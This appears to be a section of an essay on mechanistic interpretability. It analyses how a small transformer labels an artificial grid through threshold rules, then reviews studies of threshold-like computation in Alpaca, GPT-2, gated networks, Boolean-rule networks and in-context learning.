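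Goldstein's original plan failed on rows where the answer changes twice. Row 21, for example, is 1 from y = 5 to y = 52. One neuron votes for 1 with strength y − 4.5, and another votes for 0 with strength y − 52.5. At y = 112 these strengths are 107.5 and 59.5, so the answer would be 1 when it should be 0. He solved this by multiplying a vote by 100 if it applies all the way to the end of the row. At y = 53, the vote for 0 then has strength 50 and the vote for 1 has strength 48.5, so the answer is 0.

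With this change, the transformer gets all 12,769 pairs right. So a one-layer transformer can label the grid by comparing y with cutoffs, but this doesn't show whether training produced such a network. Goldstein's solution also relies on very uneven weights, which he chose by hand.

To compare his transformer with Casper's, he trained a linear probe on each network to predict its answers from its activations after attention. The probe scored 85.2% on Casper's network but 75.5% on his own. He then changed his network so that every neuron computed a cutoff minus y, which raised its score to 84.0%. The results made him slightly less confident in his hypothesis, and he concluded that the real embeddings were probably harder to interpret than he had proposed. He did not hold out any pairs to test the probes.

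Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's two directions separate the answers well, so the probe's poor performance on Casper's network surprised Goldstein. The results are compatible because a linear probe draws only one flat boundary, and the AND rule needs two.

The increase from 75.5% to 84.0% is harder to interpret. In the new version, Goldstein subtracted y from some of the cutoffs during attention. If the network still carried y separately, a linear probe could undo the subtraction, so the best possible probe would score the same on both versions. The difference might therefore come from how well each probe trained, and it would be weak evidence about which version is more like Casper's network.

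### Where the accounts coincide

Suppose b₂(y), the β filter's list for y, always rises with y, and b₁(y), the α filter's list, always falls. Then in each row, the β score is above its threshold when y is above some cutoff c(x), and the α score is above its threshold when y is below some cutoff d(x). The AND of the two filters gives label 1 when c(x) < y < d(x). These are the row cutoffs Goldstein describes, and as we saw earlier, such a rule can get all but 41 pairs right.

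Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report that low values of y lower the β score and high values raise it. They don't describe the α filter's list as falling, but when they plotted the frozen network's mistakes, those near the α threshold were towards the bottom and right of the grid. A falling rule would be weakest in the same area, because labels change from 1 to 0 at the diagonal edge there.

The accounts differ if the lists aren't monotone, because the 1s in a row could then come in separate pieces, which a cutoff can't describe. The stray lines in Goldstein's plot of the frozen network suggest that this happens to some extent.

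Goldstein's algorithm is also a form of compressed storage. It looks up which of six patterns a row has, then looks up the row's cutoffs, if it has any. Its 113 pattern entries and 90 cutoffs are enough to reproduce every label, and this total of 203 is less than half the number of entries in Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's four lists. The memorised shapes in one account and the algorithm in the other could therefore be much the same thing. Neither side found the formula x⁴/40,000, or any other formula that connects the cutoffs of different rows.

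Goldstein argued that if his account is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to detect the error. But if the filters' lists for y are roughly monotone, both accounts can be approximately right, and the scrubbing result doesn't count against his account.

### Mistakes near the curved edges

After Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's analysis, Casper still wanted to know why the network handles the horizontal bars so much better than the curved edges.

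The bars are easier to learn than they look because the network can learn each x separately, without discovering the period. It can learn that row 35 is all 1 from the 56 or so training pairs in that row, whatever the labels in row 36. Goldstein found that the network makes no mistakes on rows with a single label and tends to make more mistakes on rows with two label changes than on rows with one.

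The cutoffs are harder because each one falls in a gap of about two unseen pairs, and the row's training labels can't determine where in the gap it lies. Across the grid's 90 cutoffs, this leaves roughly 170 pairs undetermined, and both accounts predict mistakes among them.

The curves themselves may have little to do with where the network makes mistakes. Of the 90 cutoffs, 74 are on the two curved edges and only 16 are on the straight diagonal. If the network's 180 or so mistakes were spread evenly over the cutoffs, about 150 would be next to a curve and about 30 next to the diagonal. We'd need a further explanation only if far fewer than 30 were next to the diagonal.

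However, the gaps alone don't explain the number of mistakes. If each row had clean cutoffs that fitted its training pairs, and training placed each cutoff at random within its gap, we'd expect about 75 mistakes. Even if every cutoff were at the worse end of its gap, there would be about 150. The early reader's measurements imply about 160 mistakes in the unseen half and about 20 in the training half. The training mistakes show that some cutoffs lie outside their gaps or that some rows are irregular, but the cutoffs would have to be very unlucky to produce all the mistakes in the unseen half. The network's scores are probably also uneven near the cutoffs.

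Goldstein had suggested something similar, that the network never learns to count accurately in y. To test this, he added random noise to the numbers for y in his hand-built transformer. The mistakes again appeared near the edges, although one area looked different than in Casper's network. He called the experiment unscientific. Noise in almost any part of a network would first change the answers closest to a threshold, so the result fits his explanation but doesn't distinguish it from others.

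The labels are of little help in learning to count. On average, fewer than two rows change at each of the 56 places where the label changes along y. If a single row changes between two neighbouring values of y, the training half includes both pairs only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the training data contains no direct evidence of which value should score higher.

### Interpolation and program induction

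Casper declared the challenge solved, with the caveat that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had not recovered the labelling program but had argued that the network never learned it. He agreed that the network seemed to interpolate.

He thought that researchers who choose convenient models and tasks have encouraged the idea that neural networks perform program induction, finding a short program that explains their training data. If networks mostly interpolate, he argued, we shouldn't expect to find algorithms as neat as the one for modular addition. He also became less optimistic about "microscope AI", the idea of learning about a subject by studying a network trained on it, because fully understanding the network might not reveal anything useful about the subject.

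Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not see this as a failure of interpretability, since they had worked out most of what the network does. Casper agreed that it wasn't a failure in general.

Goldstein replied that interpolation and a coherent algorithm can coexist. The network might have learned the row patterns and how to combine them, while using interpolation to find the approximate cutoffs. Casper called the case for Goldstein's structure compelling and thought it explained in more detail how the network might produce the bars.

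Goldstein's suggestion fits the evidence better than either extreme. Casper cited theory about kernel-like networks to support interpolation, but we saw earlier that this network probably learned features that a kernel model lacks. Neither analysis found any sign of the labelling program's formulas, which counts against the other extreme.

The fourth premise, that scores and thresholds produce the right answers on unseen pairs, is probably true in a weak form. For the unseen pair (40, 70), the score for x = 40 comes from training on other pairs in row 40, and the score for y = 70 from other pairs in column 70. The MLP could still store some individual pairs, but two directions or four neurons reproduce so many of the answers that few can depend on this storage.

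A stronger form of the premise is that the network could work out a row's cutoff from other rows. Neither account tests this, because the random split left about half of every row in the training set. Retraining the network without the block of 240 pairs described earlier would test it directly. Both accounts allow each row to have its own cutoffs, and neither predicts whether the retrained network would put the label changes in the right places.

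## Threshold rules in other trained networks

Casper's network is one small model trained on one artificial grid. If networks tend to learn threshold rules, we should also find such rules in language models, which nobody trains specifically to learn them, and in small networks trained on labels that come from other known rules.

### A price between two bounds

The closest parallel to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's two filters joined by AND comes from Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) told it to say yes only if something cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. All amounts were between $0.00 and $9.99, and the bounds were $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. It answered 85% of the questions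 correctly without further training.

Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses about what Alpaca computes to reach its answer. Each would give the right answer to every question, so Alpaca's answers alone can't distinguish them.

| Hypothesis | What Alpaca stores | Best score | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
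| Midpoint | The midpoint of the bounds, to compare the price's distance from it with half the gap | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Interval | The two bounds as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The score is the share of interchange interventions that change Alpaca's answer as the hypothesis predicts. For example, $2.00 is below the range $4.00 to $9.00 in one question, and $7.00 is above the range $1.00 to $5.00 in a second, so both answers are no. If Alpaca stores "above the lower bound" separately, copying it from the second question into the first should change the first answer to yes, because $2.00 is already below $9.00.

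The researchers searched for where Alpaca might store each variable by training a rotation of its 4,096-dimensional activations and the number of dimensions each variable takes up. Where the search succeeded, 5% to 10% of the dimensions were enough. Two of the scores are higher than Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes.

The two hypotheses with separate threshold tests clearly did best, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the other hypotheses. The midpoint and the interval depend only on the bounds, which come before the price in the prompt, and the researchers searched mainly from the price's first digit onward. If Alpaca stored the bounds at the earlier tokens and retrieved them through attention, the swaps would have missed them.

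The variable for the lower bound also carried over to new bounds. The researchers found it using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, and it scored 0.95 when they tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The variables for both bounds still scored 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the question, and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". They scored 0.71 on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, so Alpaca probably uses the same variables when it makes mistakes.

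This is good evidence that a network can combine two threshold tests without anyone building them in. It is much weaker evidence about the scores behind the tests, because Alpaca could determine that an amount is above the lower bound either by subtracting one amount from the other or by looking up pairs of digits.

There are about 250 million possible questions, so Alpaca can't have stored an answer to each, but it could have stored a table for comparing dollar digits, which needs only 100 entries. The price shares its dollar digit with the lower bound 10% of the time, and with the upper bound another 10%. A model that compared only dollar digits and guessed when two were equal would therefore get about 90% right, which is better than Alpaca did. So the study supports the premise about combining thresholds, but leaves open whether the thresholds are applied to additive, monotone scores.

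### How reliable the swaps are

Wu and colleagues also ran their method on a network of the same design with random weights, which had learned nothing. The best score was 69%, close to the 66% for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% in the tests on new questions. Those tests therefore matter more than the high scores. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm, but their proof doesn't apply here because the method uses a rotation, which is linear.

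But linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that methods of this kind pick out both real and illusory features. It recommends applying them to the residual stream and checking a feature's role with evidence beyond the final answer. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to this criticism and includes results from another task, where the same method used 47% of the dimensions for one variable. Swapping nearly half of an activation is a weaker test than swapping 5% to 10%, because it carries over more of the network's other computations.

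A swap can also produce activations that the network would never produce on its own. Suppose its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured shifts away from natural activations for three common methods, including the one used on Alpaca, and found them in all three.

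Some of these shifts are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a value, as they might for "above the lower bound", its distance from zero doesn't matter. Other shifts can switch on normally inactive parts of the network, which may happen to produce the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues trained the map with an added term that kept the swapped activations closer to natural ones. In the Alpaca set-up, this didn't lower the accuracy of the swaps, so the shifts probably don't explain the high scores.

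The more serious gap is that the main experiments swap the two variables but never remove them. If removing them didn't change Alpaca's accuracy, that would mean it normally answers some other way.

### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small, a much smaller language model, compares numbers. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the probability it assigned to each possible pair of final digits. Any number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

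On 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of later years exceeded that of the other years by 82 percentage points on average. This measure alone doesn't show a threshold, because a model that always answered 99 would score 100. The researchers therefore also subtracted the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it, and the difference averaged 6 percentage points. A model that ruled out all earlier years and spread its probability evenly over the later ones would average about 5 points, so GPT-2's cutoff is fairly sharp.

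But the probabilities drop about 15 to 20 years after the cutoff, perhaps because wars and dynasties in the training text rarely last longer. GPT-2's output rises and then falls as the end year increases, much like row 16 of Casper's grid.

To find which components produce the cutoff, Hanna and colleagues replaced the start year with 01 along one path through the network at a time. A component that normally raises the scores of years after 32 should then raise those of years after 01, including wrong ones such as 15. Several attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four of the twelve layers do most of the remaining computation. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raise the scores of all later years, while the one in layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. When the correct start year passed only through these heads and MLPs,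 GPT-2 kept about 89% of its original 82-point difference; when it passed through everything else instead, the difference was −37 points.

GPT-2's final scores for the end years can't be additive, with each score equal to a(start) + b(end). A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change those probabilities. The a(start) term would therefore cancel, and GPT-2 would make the same prediction after 1732 as after 1780.

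In GPT-2, a neuron's activation depends on the start year and scales a fixed pattern of support for the different end years. No single neuron can produce the right cutoff for every start year, but several can approximate it together. For example, one neuron might switch on for start years above 20 and reduce support for all end years up to 20, while others do the same at 40, 60 and 80. A start year of 45 would then rule out every end year up to 40. Adding the effects of the ten most important neurons in the MLP of layer 10 produces a rough cutoff, and including more neurons makes it sharper. The study doesn't establish that each neuron's activation rises or falls steadily with the start year, as it would in this example.

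Evidence that GPT-2 uses the order of the years is also weak. In a plot of the two main components of the MLPs' input, the start years lie in order along a curve, but removing these components hardly changed GPT-2's performance. Erasing all linearly decodable information about the start year from the attention heads' output lowered the difference only from 82 to 65 points.

Memorisation is more plausible here than for Alpaca, because there are fewer than 10,000 pairs of start and end years. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the MLPs could be a lookup table of which years come after which. If so, GPT-2 uses the table in many contexts. The same components produced 89% of its performance on price ranges such as "from $1732 to $17". They also caused GPT-2 to wrongly predict a later year for a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17".

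The study therefore gives some evidence that networks combine thresholds, but little evidence that each score is monotone. It does not settle whether GPT-2 applies a rule or has memorized pairs of years.

### Boundaries that move during training

With language models, we don't know which rule would be the correct explanation. In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the rule themselves. They labelled points with a decision tree that goes left or right at each step by comparing a weighted sum of all the inputs with zero. Each comparison divides the space along a hyperplane. With four levels, the tree has 15 hyperplanes.

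This tree is hard to learn one split at a time. Each side of every hyperplane has equal numbers of positive and negative points, so the result of a single comparison doesn't help to predict the label. A method that builds a tree by always choosing the most informative next split therefore has no basis for choosing these hyperplanes.

A deep linearly gated network (DLGN) is designed so that its boundaries can be listed. Each neuron has a gate that opens when a weighted sum of the inputs is at least zero. A path through the network takes one neuron from each layer and adds a fixed amount to the output if all its gates are open. Each path is therefore an AND of threshold tests, and the output is a weighted sum over the paths. A network with four layers of 20 neurons has 160,000 paths but only 80 gates, so its output can change only at 80 known hyperplanes.

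They trained this network on 30,000 points with 100 inputs each and measured how closely its hyperplanes matched the tree's. Before training, the nearest gate to each of the tree's 15 hyperplanes was tilted away from it by about 72 to 80 degrees. After training, every one of the 15 had a gate within 6 degrees of it.

Only 36 of the 80 gates ended up within about 17 degrees of a hyperplane in the tree. Thirteen of them were near the hyperplane at the top, but most of the lower hyperplanes had only one or two gates that close. Someone who didn't know the tree would have had trouble telling from one trained network which gates mattered.

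Banerjee and colleagues used the clustering at the top to rebuild the tree. They found the largest cluster of gates, used its centre as the first comparison, split the data there, and trained a new network on each half. They repeated this at each level. The table compares the extracted tree's accuracy on new points with that of other methods.

| Inputs | Training points | DLGN | Extracted tree | ReLU network | Kernel method | Ordinary decision tree |
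|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 76.5% | 57.3% |
| 100 | 30,000 | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 65.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 62.3% | 51.5% |

The result with 100 inputs is good evidence that thresholds can produce correct answers on unseen cases. The points lie on a sphere, and even the nearest of 30,000 training points is usually more than 60 degrees from a new point. Copying nearby labels can't work well at that distance, and the kernel method, which relies on similarity to training points, did poorly. But with 500 inputs, there were only 100 training points per input, and none of the methods learned the tree.

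The design guarantees the other premises. A weighted sum is always additive and monotone in each input, the gates are thresholds, and the paths combine them. Training found where to put the thresholds, but it didn't have to discover that thresholds were useful. The inputs were numbers, so the network didn't have to learn their order as Casper's did. The ReLU network's accuracy suggests that it learned something similar, but its boundaries are harder to list, and the researchers measured movement only in the DLGN.

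### Rules in the signs of the weights

We can read the rule directly from the weights of some ordinary ReLU networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on rules such as (x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃), with inputs of 0 or 1. Like the lender's rule of the same form, this rule can't be expressed by a points card, so the network needs several thresholds.

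One network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons had to learn the AND of each of eight pairs of inputs. After training, it used several neurons for each pair and shared them between pairs, even though a single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of one pair and there were enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights on the same six neurons, while x₃ and x₄, which weren't a pair, had only two such neurons in common. When x₃ and x₁₁ were both 1, six neurons pushed the output toward "true". Together, x₃ and x₄ produced only a weak push, which another neuron with a negative output weight cancelled.

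Adler and colleagues recovered the pairs from the first layer's weights, without running the network or training a probe. They ignored the weights' signs and matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar in size. They tested this on ten random rules for each network size and amount of training data. The method nearly always identified every pair when the network had enough data to learn its rule well.

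The next experiment tested how many rules a network can hold. These networks had 32 inputs, and each AND joined four of them. With 64 hidden neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 neurons that pushed the output toward "true" and gave all four of its inputs positive weights. Random weight signs would give about 2.

This can't continue as the number of ANDs grows. About half the neurons vote for "true", and about half of each neuron's weights are positive. With n neurons of 32 weights each, the neurons that vote for "true" have about 32n/4 = 8n positive weights. That is enough for 2n non-overlapping groups of four, or 2n/k groups for each of k ANDs. When there are as many ANDs as neurons, each AND gets about two groups, which is roughly when the networks began to make mistakes. The researchers found no sign that the networks had another method to use instead.

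*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, also argues for reading Boolean rules from the signs of weights. Its examples are small networks too, so we don't know whether the method would work on models as large as Alpaca or GPT-2.

These networks are strong evidence that training can find and combine thresholds. They can't show whether scores rise steadily, because an input with only two values has no intermediate steps at which a score could reverse. They also show that a monotone rule can include parts that don't rise. The rules above never change from true to false when an input changes from 0 to 1, but about half of the neurons pushed the output toward "false". In the 16-input network, many of these neurons gave the two inputs of a pair opposite signs, so they responded when one was present without the other.

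### Extracting rules from any network

Turning neurons into rules is a much older idea than mechanistic interpretability. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) divides the earlier methods into two main groups. Some convert each neuron into a logical rule and combine the rules layer by layer. Others treat the network as a black box and fit a decision tree or a list of rules to its outputs. The methods that convert neurons generally assumed that each neuron is either on or off, which poorly describes a ReLU neuron.

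Lal and Mithal extend these methods to ReLU networks. They divide the possible inputs into groups within which each neuron's output is a linear function, then work out the network's output in each group. In their example, a small network classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). One of its two hidden neurons adds 4 for red, 1 for yellow, 1 for small and 2 for medium or big, then subtracts 5. The result is positive only for red tomatoes that are medium or big, which are also the only ones the whole network classifies as ripe.

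The extracted rules give the same answer as the network on every input. A short list of rules could be evidence that the network itself uses rules, but the list's accuracy is not, because a lookup table would also produce a perfectly accurate list, with one rule for each entry.

But the length of the list also depends on the kind of rule we allow. *NN2Rules* treats each value of an input as a separate category, so "medium or big" takes two rules. If we applied it to a network that labelled Casper's whole grid correctly, it would replace "y is above 64.5" in row 40 with a separate rule for each of the row's 113 values of y. The 43 rows with a single label would take at least one rule each and the other 70 would take 113 each, or nearly 8,000 in total. Three thresholds per row describe the same grid with 339 numbers. A method that ignores the order of an input's values can therefore turn a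 simple threshold into a long list of rules.

### Boundaries from examples in a prompt

Language models can also learn a classification task from examples in their prompt, without changing their weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 256 labelled points, each with two numerical coordinates. They asked for the label of every point on a 50 × 50 grid and drew the resulting boundary. In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two classes, so one additive score with one threshold would have been enough to separate them.

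None of the six models produced a clean decision boundary in the main comparison, which used 128 examples. Their answers formed scattered patches, so a small change in one coordinate could switch the label and another could switch it back. This was true of GPT-4o and of models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Reordering the examples or renaming the classes also changed the boundary.

The models were still often accurate. With more examples, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved about as fast as standard classifiers that draw smooth boundaries. The patches may have had little effect on test accuracy because the test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covered the space around and between those clusters.

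These patches are evidence against the claim, at least for these models and this way of learning. One threshold on monotone scores can't produce them, because it changes the answer at most once along a row. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 128 examples didn't remove the patches. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 1,000 other classification tasks made its boundaries smoother, but only when the training changed the embeddings or the attention layers rather than just the final readout. So the models could learn smoother boundaries, but they hadn't learned them from ordinary text. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may draw smoother boundaries without this extra training.
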